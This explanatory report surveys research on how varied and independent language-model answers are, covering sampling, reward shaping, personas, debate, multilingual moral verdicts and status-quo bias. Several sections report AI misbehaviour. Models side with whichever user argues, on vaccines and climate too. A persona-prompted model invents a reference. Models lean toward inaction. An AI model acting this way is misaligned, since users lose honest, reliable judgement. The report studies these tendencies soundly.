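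Parikh and Liu may have reached different results because they used different measures and data. Parikh scored closeness to other models' answers, while Liu looked at repetition within a model. The Instruct version also shows that preference tuning can remove a lot of variety when fine-tuning has left a lot. On present evidence, base models already lean towards the common answers, and the largest loss of variety usually comes from supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The leading commercial models may differ because their developers may rely much more on reinforcement learning, but those developers don't release the checkpoints needed to test this.

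### Two DeepSeek releases and the effect of reasoning

Two DeepSeek models show how much post-training decisions matter. V3-0324 and V3.2 both descend from the V3 base model, with some continued training before V3.2. In the census, V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest of all 105 models. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven. V3.2 sometimes named Esperanto as a language or crimson as a colour.

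Most of the difference between V3.2 and V3-0324 comes from how widely V3.2 samples. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, the gap shrank from about 1.6 bits to 0.55. Training on model-written reasoning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. V3-0324, which gives conventional answers, was trained partly on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, but V3.2 or its predecessors were also trained on model-written reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 models later returned to 1.8–1.9 bits.

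Users can't choose how a model is trained, but many assistants let them switch off step-by-step reasoning. As the previous section described, doing this made one-word answers less conventional in the census. Karouzos and colleagues tried something similar with Think, inserting an empty block where its reasoning would go. Its final answers became no more varied on most tasks, although its stories varied slightly more. Accuracy fell by 8% on IFEval and by 32% on geometry problems.

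These results are compatible, because a model's answers can become less conventional without becoming more varied. Think was also not trained with an empty block, whereas Parikh tested models with a built-in switch for reasoning. Turning reasoning off may help someone who wants an uncommon tree, but it is a bad idea for a calculation.

### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues tried to increase variety with *min-p*, a sampling method that discards words far less probable than the top one. The answers remained very similar, and in the original version of their paper they concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other methods. They also point out that human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity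 over ordinary sampling.

They then tested five rewordings of the metaphor requests from their reanalysis of the Hivemind paper, using the same 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and choose something else. The poet prompt more than tripled the variety of the pooled answers, from 13.8 to 44.8, on one embedding measure that estimates how many dimensions the answers spread across.

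The ideas themselves changed less. Among the answers that an AI labeller could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to 34–35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

Even the fall in the top idea's share is uncertain, because the share of answers the labeller could not classify rose from 0.20 to 0.39–0.45. The top idea's share of all answers fell by roughly the same amount, about 0.2. The rewordings may have produced new ideas that fit no label, or the same river metaphor in language too elaborate for the labeller to recognise. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the metaphors, so any loss in quality is unknown.

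Models also favour a few answers when asked for something original. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different fruits, compared with four when asked simply for a fruit. But durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, so the effective number of answers was at most about five.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* describes a prompting method of the same name that asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability, as in "Generate five jokes about coffee with their probabilities." A model that tends to give its most typical answer repeats the same joke whenever someone asks for one. When someone asks for a list, its most typical answer will usually contain different jokes, so the same tendency produces more variety.

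The researchers tested the method on 2025 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They collected 30 answers to each prompt and measured variety by average cosine distance, as a percentage. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | One answer at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
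| Poems | Embedding score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Embedding score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Embedding score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The main claim is that the method increases variety in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times. Asking for a plain list achieves 59% to 89% of the gain in embedding scores, depending on the task. Human raters also found that adding probabilities made little difference for jokes, but for poems and stories they saw most of the improvement only when the prompt asked for probabilities too. A person who wants variety can therefore start by asking for five answers in one message, and adding "with their probabilities" may increase the variety further.

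The basic version lowered quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less in larger models. Asking the model to think first, or spreading the list over several turns, avoided this loss and improved quality in the larger models. In the researchers' own tests, the method did not reduce factual accuracy or safety. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

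In one test, the extra variety made a model's output more useful for training another model. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 maths problems under each prompting method, another model solved them, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the problems and solutions. Its average accuracy on three maths tests was 40.7% beforehand. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered it to 34.5%, while training on problems requested as a plain list raised it to 42.1%, and as a list with probabilities to 45.5%. These results fit the evidence that repetitive training examples harm a model.

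These tests measured how much one model's answers varied. They don't show whether two users would get different lists or whether rival models would list the same five jokes. Verbalized sampling gives one council more slogans to choose from, but fifty councils might still be choosing from much the same list.

### Changing the reward

Developers can instead change what training aims for, so that users don't need a special prompt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes *inverse probability scaling*, which divides an answer's reward by its current probability, so a rare good answer gets a larger reward than a common one. Without any other penalty, each answer's final probability is meant to be proportional to its original reward. The three slogans with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 would then have probabilities of about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, instead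 of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. However, a mediocre slogan with a reward of 0.5 would still appear half as often as the best one, so developers would need a reward that falls steeply for poor answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by protecting only good answers. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a minimum score and leaves the reward of any answer below it unchanged. Among the answers above it, the method picks the one with the highest starting probability, called z, and gives every other good answer y a reward of

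r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The second term compensates exactly for y's lower starting probability. In the slogan example, with β = 0.05 and a minimum score of 0.9, the adjusted rewards are 1.000, 1.026 and 1.046, so the optimum gives each slogan a probability of one-third. In many runs of the two-number test, the model trained with this method learned to produce 1 and 2 almost equally often.

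The gains were smaller on realistic requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave. The original model averaged 4.01, and the model trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method averaged 3.88. The two versions of MARA averaged 4.14 and 4.62. Standard errors were about 0.25, so only the second is a convincing improvement on the standard method. Variety measured with embeddings fell from 0.220 in the original model to 0.192 after standard training, and MARA did not restore it, with scores of 0.186 and 0.193.

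MARA caused almost no measured loss in quality. It scored slightly lower than the standard method on the reward used in training (15.3–15.4 compared with 15.6), but higher on a reward model not used in training (1.45–1.60 compared with 1.28). Both scores come from automated judges, which may rate typical text more highly.

The researchers also used MARA to train models that design drug molecules. In one task, at the lower of two quality thresholds, MARA found 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, and an established method found 6,569. MARA did not find more structurally distinct groups of molecules (59 compared with 67), although the results varied between runs.

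## Does one model asked to take several viewpoints give independent judgements?

A user can ask the same model to answer as several different people instead of retraining it or consulting a rival model. A viewpoint prompt may change an answer's wording, the considerations it raises, or its verdict (the position or action it recommends). The four answers about the high street differed in wording and considerations but shared a verdict. Even answers that differ in all three may not be independent in Condorcet's sense, because they may tend to be wrong on the same questions.

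### Answering as an expert

Giving a model a role can draw out knowledge that it omits when answering without one. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real chats in which users gave a model a role and a task, such as writing a short guideline on heart failure as a cardiologist. They made a copy of each request without the role and compared eight models' answers to the two versions. An AI judge scored most qualities against a checklist, and a program checked whether the answers followed simple instructions such as "no commas".

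With a role, six of the models scored 8 to 20 percentage points higher for expert depth, and the other two hardly changed. All eight scored 17 to 30 points lower for following the simple instructions. In the heart failure example, the model answering as a cardiologist also made up a reference, although the average score for avoiding unsupported specifics changed by less than 2.5 points in every model.

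These scores measure how well a model carries out a task, not whether two roles reach different conclusions. Every role draws on the same training text, so a "cardiologist" and a "pharmacist" may give the same wrong dose for a drug, and the expert tone may make the error more convincing.

### How much do personas broaden the considerations?

*More Is Not More* measured the range of opinions that personas produce. It put 100 questions from real users to seven models, including one about why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. The models answered with no persona, as someone with a stated occupation, or as someone described more fully in one of three ways, the longest being a biography of about 150 words. Each level of description covered the same 20 people. Another model split the answers into separate opinions, and the study then sorted these into categories and measured the average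 cosine distance between them.

A single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" increased the average distance in all seven models, by 0.03 to 0.08. Replacing that sentence with a full biography added at most another 0.04, and slightly reduced the distance in two models. Adding only a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation made the opinions less varied in three models, perhaps because those details call up stereotypes. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

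Personas also produced fewer opinions, 204 per question with full biographies compared with 338 without a persona. But in samples of equal size, the opinions produced with biographies covered 13% to 61% more categories.

Adding personas helped more than lengthening their descriptions. When the study divided the 20 personas into groups of five, 59% to 82% of the categories in one group had no close match in another. Some of this difference is due to chance, since about 30% of categories had no match even between two random halves of the answers given without personas. The chance level for the groups of five is probably higher than 30%, because they contained fewer opinions than those halves.

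Human ratings offer only weak support. Twenty-seven people compared pairs of answers from the same persona, one given only an occupation and the other also given demographic details. They judged the occupation-only answer broader 38% of the time and the more detailed one broader 29% of the time. When the comparison was with full biographies, the figures were 44% and 27%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and two people who rated the same occupation–demographics pair agreed only about half the time. The raters also never compared answers given with and without a persona, so the main finding relies on embeddings, which can register a change in framing as a change in opinion.

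### What happens when personas talk to each other?

*More Is Not More* also had five personas hold a discussion. They first answered separately. In each of two further rounds, every persona saw the whole discussion so far and added to it, without being told to agree or disagree.

The discussion seemed to lead the personas to adopt shared framings. Biographies increased the number of opinion categories by 46% when each persona gave one answer alone and by 82% when each answered two neutral follow-up questions alone, but by only 15% in the discussion. On the question about assertive women, the personas settled on one account, in which boys learn gender roles in childhood, the media reinforce those roles, and education and exposure are the remedy.

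This comparison exaggerates the effect of discussion, because the discussion had five personas and the other two formats had 20. Other measurements show less convergence. Biographies increased the average distance between opinions by 12% to 14% in all three formats, and the pool of opinions became slightly more varied with each round of discussion. Five personas also produced more varied opinions in discussion than when each answered once. The discussion probably gave the personas a common storyline without removing most of their differences.

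In a test with one model, an instruction to bring out differences raised the number of opinions from 72 to 120 per question but left the average distance about the same (0.716, compared with 0.723 under the neutral instruction). This may be because a rebuttal usually stays on the subject of the point it rebuts. An instruction to contribute something new lowered the distance to 0.680, below the 0.690 produced by an instruction to seek agreement.

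After subtracting the chance level, about half of the categories found in discussions were missing from separate interviews, and vice versa. Someone who wants a wide range of considerations can therefore run both and merge the results.

### Does debate beat a simple vote?

Developers use a similar procedure, called *multi-agent debate*, to improve accuracy on checkable questions. Several copies of a model first answer the question separately. A program then shows each copy the others' answers and reasoning and prompts it to reconsider. After a fixed number of rounds, the program takes a majority vote on the final answers or has another model choose one.

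When a debate ends in a vote, the vote may be the reason it works. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate and voting on seven benchmarks and found that a majority vote without discussion accounted for most of the gains that others had credited to debate. They explain this with a mathematical model called a *martingale*, in which a debater's average belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next.

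In a simplified model of debate, discussion does not change the expected share of right answers. Suppose five solvers are each right 70% of the time, independently, so a majority vote is right 84% of the time. In each round of discussion, every solver adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself. If three of the five are right at the start, each solver has a three in five chance of being right after the round, so the expected share of right answers is still three in five.

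After one round, however, the majority is right only 76% of the time, down from 84%, because chance sometimes turns a correct majority into a wrong one. If the solvers continue until they all agree, the unanimous answer is right 70% of the time, no better than one solver alone. If every solver instead adopted the majority's answer, the group would still be right 84% of the time, so the discussion would have added nothing.

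Debate improves on voting only if more solvers switch from wrong answers to right ones than from right to wrong. This can happen when a solver can point to a specific mistake, such as a dropped minus sign. Choi and colleagues found that debate improved when they biased the solvers' updates towards correct answers.

Evidence from other kinds of argument is mixed. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) cites Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that training debaters to be more persuasive helped a separate judge find the truth. It also cites Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models reverse an evaluation when someone pushes back, even when they can judge the two arguments correctly side by side. A debater may therefore give too much weight to an objection it hears last.

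Solvers in a debate have read one another's work by the time they give their final answers, so five matching answers at the end should not be counted as five separate votes. Anyone who wants to count votes should record the first-round answers, before the discussion starts.

### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and this working often reads like an argument, with phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right". *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these models reason well partly because they simulate a conversation among different perspectives. The researchers collected the working, or *traces*, of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and of ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems.

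The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate how many perspectives each trace contained. Gemini also filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, described its expertise and assigned every word in the trace to a perspective. It identified five perspectives in one chemistry trace, including a sceptical checker and an expert who recalled similar reactions. In the trace from the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for the same problem, it found a single generalist.

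Kim and colleagues tested this method on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true number, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The judge assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

DeepSeek-R1's traces contained much more of this conversational behaviour than DeepSeek-V3's. After controlling for length, the share of traces with question-and-answer exchanges was about 35 percentage points higher, and the share with shifts in perspective was 21 points higher. Kim and colleagues also ran experiments, because this correlation does not show that the conversation improves the answers.

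In one experiment, they found a pattern of activity in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output that was linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in conversation. Strengthening this pattern while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, raised accuracy from 27% to 55%. But a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four points more than a randomly chosen non-conversational one, so most of the gain seems specific to surprise. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results almost six more times per trace. Surprise may therefore help by prompting checks, whether or not another "perspective" does the checking.

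In another experiment, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on the same kind of puzzle. Although they rewarded only correct answers and the right format, the model's reasoning came to include more self-questioning and conflicting ideas. The model learned faster if it was first trained on dialogues between invented solvers. Forty steps into the reward training, it solved 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for a version first trained on ordinary monologues. The gap was larger for a small Llama model, at 40% and 18% after 150 steps. This is good evidence that a conversational format can help small models learn to solve puzzles.

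None of this makes the voices in a trace independent. The same model produces them all, and each voice comes after everything the earlier ones wrote. A novelist who has the date of a battle wrong can write a convincing quarrel between two characters who both get it wrong too. A judge would be correct to count two voices, but the second character's agreement would be no evidence for the date. The test on human debates shows that the judge can separate people who really were separate, but a trace has no true number of speakers to check the estimate against.

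Researchers could test for independence by having the model answer separately from each perspective and checking whether the wrong answers fall on different problems. The accuracy results above don't test this because they are for whole traces, each with one final answer.

### Verdicts that change with the language

A model's verdict can also change when the same question is asked in another language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Verdicts differed between languages on translated versions of the same dilemmas. One set of dilemmas came with judgements from native speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

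The reasons changed less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had an AI judge label the ethical theories in the explanations of one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences, was the most common theory in five of the six languages, while duty-based reasoning was the most common in Hindi. The researchers conclude that changing the language changes the model's judgement without giving it the moral outlook of that language's speakers.

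Part of the result may simply be due to the models understanding Hindi less well, which would make them match Hindi speakers less often whatever their moral outlook. A model's written explanation may also differ from the process that produced its verdict. Neither possibility would make the Hindi answer a useful second opinion on the English one.

People who want a Korean view, for example, often write in English and ask the model to answer as a native Korean speaker. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested this shortcut with 600 questions from an online advice forum, 12 languages besides English and eight models. The model either received and answered the question in one of the 12 languages, or answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language. It also had to choose whether to confront the problem directly, redirect it (through mediation or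 compromise, for instance) or disengage.

| Recommended action | English, no persona | Other language | English, as a "native speaker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Disengage | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

The persona moved the overall recommendations by less than two percentage points from the plain English answers, while the change of language moved them by more than five. These are net changes, so more individual recommendations may have switched, in both directions. The persona had a clearer effect on style. The persona answers used more positive and friendly words than the answers in the other language, but gave less concrete help with planning a conversation or anticipating the other person's reaction.

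The gap between the two methods remained when Won and Hu used only the most accurate translations. They caution that their results don't show how real speakers of Korean or any other language would answer.

### Verdicts that follow the user

A model may also change its verdict to agree with the user. This tendency is called *sycophancy*, and it can make one model appear to hold several views. Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from a wealth tax to vaccine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. In each five-turn conversation, the user either kept pressing the model for its opinion or only argued a case.

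In a sample of 300 conversations, the model sided with a committed user who asked for its opinion 22% of the time in the first turn and 71% of the time in the fifth. When the user argued instead, those figures were 41% and 78%.

For comparison, a model with a fixed opinion on every topic would side with half of the committed users, because each topic has a supporter and an opponent. Part of the rise from 22% comes from models that started neutral and later took a side. Even with undecided users who asked for an opinion, models took a side in 96% of conversations by the fourth turn.

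A stricter measure avoids this problem by counting a topic as sycophantic only if the model agreed with both the supporter and the opponent. The median model did this on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued. Some models even gave in to users who argued against vaccines, evolution or human-caused climate change.

When users argued, Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 95% of topics, Sabiá-4 on 92%, Kimi K2 on 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8%. Sabiá-4 comes from Maritaca AI, where most of the study's authors work. An AI judge classified all the replies, and when the researchers repeated 148 conversations with the same settings, they got the same verdict only 79% of the time. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any one topic.

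Changing one's mind after a good argument is reasonable, so the researchers also varied which model played the user. On topics where the tested model had stayed neutral with an undecided user, Claude Opus 4.6 won it over 84% of the time and a smaller model, Sabiazinho-4, 77%. Where the tested model had already taken a side, the figures were 71% and 59%. Better arguments did matter, particularly against an existing opinion. But a model that gives way to both the supporter and the opponent of the same claim cannot be following the better argument both times.

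A viewpoint prompt may work similarly, because "answer as an environmentalist" already suggests what the answer should be. If a user asks once as a supporter and once as an opponent and gets different verdicts, the difference may only reflect what the user wrote.

### Why a changed verdict is not a second opinion

A sycophantic model's agreement is weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose a model agrees with users 90% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. By Bayes' rule, its agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, compared with 2.33 for each independent assistant in the consultation example. Its disagreement is stronger evidence, because it halves those odds (0.1/0.2).

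Changes of verdict can also make a panel look more independent than it is. Suppose a model estimates a number from several viewpoints, and write the error of the answer from viewpoint i as

eᵢ = m + dᵢ.

Here m is the error that all the answers share, and dᵢ is a random shift that the viewpoint causes. If the shifts are unrelated to m and to one another, the correlation between two answers' errors is

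φ = Var(m) / (Var(m) + Var(d)).

If viewpoints cause no shift and the shared error has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is 1. Four answers then count as one, and their average has a typical error of 10. If each viewpoint also adds a shift with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the Kish formula gives 1.6 effective votes. But the typical error of the average rises to √(100 + 100/4), or about 11.2. The answers look more independent only because each one has become less accurate, and the user would have done better without viewpoints.

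Asking for several viewpoints improves the verdict only if it reduces the shared error m, for example by bringing up a relevant fact that the model leaves out when asked directly. Only evidence from outside the model can expose an error that appears in every viewpoint.

Considerations, unlike votes, can be useful without coming from independent sources. If one persona out of 20 mentions that two drugs interact, a doctor can look up the interaction even if the other 19 don't mention it. The experiments in *More Is Not More* suggest collecting such points by giving many personas a one-sentence role each, having them answer separately, and merging their lists. If all 20 recommend the same treatment, the doctor should count that as one model's recommendation.

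On contested questions, a user can learn from a merged list of the personas' arguments which arguments exist, but not how many people hold them, because the user chose how many personas to create and whom they would represent.

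## Do models agree on moral and political questions that divide people?

Rival models tend to give similar moral advice, even about dilemmas that divide people. They seem almost identical when researchers add up their choices over thousands of dilemmas, but less alike when researchers compare their verdicts on individual dilemmas, their reasons or their political opinions.

### Ten models, one set of values?

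Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. In one, a parent is upset that a former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend's home without discussing it first. For each post, two models wrote possible actions, each meant to express one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition, achievement or benevolence. Each question offered four of these actions, which in this case included insisting on being consulted about all such plans and proposing a meeting to go over what the parents had agreed.

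Ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, answered five questions about each post (Grok 4 answered only a tenth of them). The researchers calculated how often each model chose each of ten values, and these percentages make up the model's value profile. Two profiles have a correlation of 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 Americans who answered questions from the same collection, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

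Part of this contrast arises because each person answered only about 107 questions, while most models answered 15,000. If everyone held the same values, and the true percentages in their shared profile had a standard deviation of four points, chance would add about 2.6 points of noise to each percentage after 107 questions, but only 0.2 after 15,000. Two people's profiles would then have a correlation of about 0.7, and two models' profiles nearly 1. Noise on this scale would hardly ever produce a correlation of −0.79, so the people's values really did differ, but part of the measured difference was noise.

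The average profile of the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the models. The models therefore resemble the human average, but many individual people are far from that average.

### Matching profiles, different verdicts

A value profile doesn't record which choice a model made in each dilemma. Suppose two models face the same ten dilemmas, each a choice between security and independence. One model chooses independence in dilemmas 1 to 6, and the other chooses it in dilemmas 5 to 10. Both choose independence 60% of the time, so their profiles are identical, but they agree only on dilemmas 5 and 6. Real models probably agree much more often, but a correlation of 1.00 between their profiles doesn't show that they do.

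Profiles may also match because some options are better advice. In the case of the three-year-old, a meeting is a moderate step that people with different values might recommend, while demanding a say in all future plans could start a quarrel. If the actions written for one value tend to sound reasonable and those for another pushy, every sensible adviser will appear to hold the same values. That would help explain why the average person matched the models so well.

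### Where people are split

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared human and model verdicts on individual moral dilemmas. They took 1,618 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters gave about 32 verdicts on each. The forum was probably in the models' training data, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 then classified the behaviour in each dilemma as acceptable or unacceptable, once for each human verdict.

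The models' verdicts were close to the human proportions where at least 90% of people agreed, and less close as disagreement grew. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. If people split evenly, a gap that size means a model gives one verdict 84% of the time. The models usually favoured "acceptable".

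A model could produce this pattern without misjudging any dilemma. If it always gave the majority's verdict, it would be off by 5 points where 95% of people agree and by 45 where only 55% do. A person with settled opinions would match the range of human views just as poorly if asked 32 times. But when Russo and colleagues drew the verdicts from all ten models, the gap on the most divisive dilemmas was still about 30 points, so combining the models restored little of the missing disagreement.

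The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they cited, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the values cited by models and 5.5% of those cited by people. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both groups, so the models repeat people's most common reasons and mostly leave out the rest. Part of the difference is probably due to comparing a handful of models with thousands of commenters.

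### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models that reach the same moral verdict also give the same reasons for it. Three people judged each of 500 short cases from an existing set of moral questions and, for most kinds of case, picked their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models did the same.

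The three leading models matched the majority verdict on these fairly clear cases 88% to 89% of the time. They agreed with one another on 91% of verdicts, only slightly more than the 88% agreement among people.

The results were different for their reasons. In the first two rows of the table, respondents could choose several moral principles, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. The score is the number of principles both respondents chose, divided by the number either chose. In the last row, they could give only one reason, and the score is how often the two reasons matched.

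| Type of case | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Claims about fair treatment | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

A model's reasons overlap with a person's only slightly less than two people's reasons overlap with each other. Most of the difference between models' and people's reasons, which Machidon and colleagues emphasise, is therefore ordinary human disagreement. The resemblance between the models' stated reasons is more striking, although some of it may come from how many principles each model tends to select.

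People who reach the same verdict for different reasons may disagree about a new case. Two people may both think it wrong to read a partner's messages, one because it breaks a promise and the other because it is disrespectful. If the couple never made such a promise, only the second person still has a reason to object. Similarly, a model that has matched someone's verdicts so far, but for different reasons, could give a different verdict on the next case.

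### The pull of the existing policy

Models can also agree on a contested question because they share a bias toward the status quo. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. They published it in *Environmental Research Communications* as *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. In one of their prompts, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In another version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

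The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, in which cutting emissions conflicted with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100 and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots recommended going ahead about 34% of the time when the plan was new and about 70% when it already existed. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

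Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) overstates the result by reporting that chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. The average rate roughly doubled, from 34% to 70%. The 7.5 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The two averages alone give an odds ratio of (0.70/0.30)/(0.34/0.66), or about 4.5. The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same scenario.

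Some caution about change is reasonable, because a town has already spent resources setting up its existing policy and may have had good reasons for adopting it. But this should matter mainly when the arguments on each side are nearly balanced. The scenarios ranged from trivial trade-offs to enormous ones, so a 36-point swing suggests that the framing often outweighed the merits.

A habit of saying "no" would look much like a preference for the status quo, since "no" to introducing a policy and "no" to repealing it both leave things as they are. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and also leaned towards "no" when a question was reworded so that "yes" was the equivalent answer.

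The four answers about the high street may reflect the same caution, because a partial six-month closure is a small and reversible change. If the street had been closed to cars for years and the officer had asked whether to reopen it, the assistant might have recommended leaving it closed.

### Do models share a political outlook?

Researchers usually measure a model's politics with a questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, for example, places people on an economic scale and a social one. *The Hidden Bias* (2026) used this test and found that every model in the study leaned left.

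However, questionnaires are a doubtful guide to models' views. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) links the left-leaning scores to sycophancy, since a model that assumes the questioner is a left-leaning researcher may adjust its answers to match. Models' stated values also differ from what they recommend. In the study by Huang and colleagues, models' answers to a values questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values they chose in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people.

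There is also evidence that models differ. In a blog post, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) summarises a test in which *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in about 100 countries. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had very similar results, but DeepSeek R1 was far apart from V4 Flash, a later model from the same company. These differences are compatible with nearly identical value profiles, because two models could differ about religion and still both tell a worried parent to arrange a meeting.

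The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* makes a model choose between two people, companies or countries, for example by asking whose growing influence it would welcome more. Each pair appears in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option. The dashboard converts the choices into ratings using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means the model should choose the higher-rated option about 64% of the time. The dashboard publishes separate rankings for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so readers can check whether the models favour the same options.

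The rankings leave out any reply in which a model refuses to choose, so a model that declines half of the comparisons is ranked only on the half it answered. And the preference a model states when forced to choose between two countries may never affect the advice it gives in ordinary conversation.

### What agreement among moral traditions can show

A model might defend the same verdict from several moral traditions. If people working in those traditions had reached that verdict independently, their agreement might be evidence for it, but philosophers disagree about how strong that evidence would be.

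In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three moral theories lead to the same principles. In his version of Kant's ethics, people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon favor principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists favor those whose general acceptance would make things go best. Parfit compared the theories' supporters to people climbing one mountain from different sides. If he was right, their long disagreement is a weaker reason to doubt that moral questions have true answers.

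The theories agreed only after Parfit had revised them, and many Kantians reject his version of Kant. The theories also did not develop independently. Philosophers test them against the same examples, such as a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five, and revise any theory that gives an unacceptable answer. The theories therefore agree about the surgeon partly because philosophers adjusted them to, much as scientific models can agree because they share an assumption. Agreement on a problem that nobody had used to adjust the theories would be better evidence.

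In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a society could be stable and just when its citizens would never agree on religion or philosophy. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Catholic may support freedom of worship because faith must be free to be sincere, and an atheist because the state should have no say in what people believe. Rawls contrasted this with a truce that either side would break once it became strong enough. An overlapping consensus makes a principle a fair basis for living together, but it doesn't prove that the principle is true.

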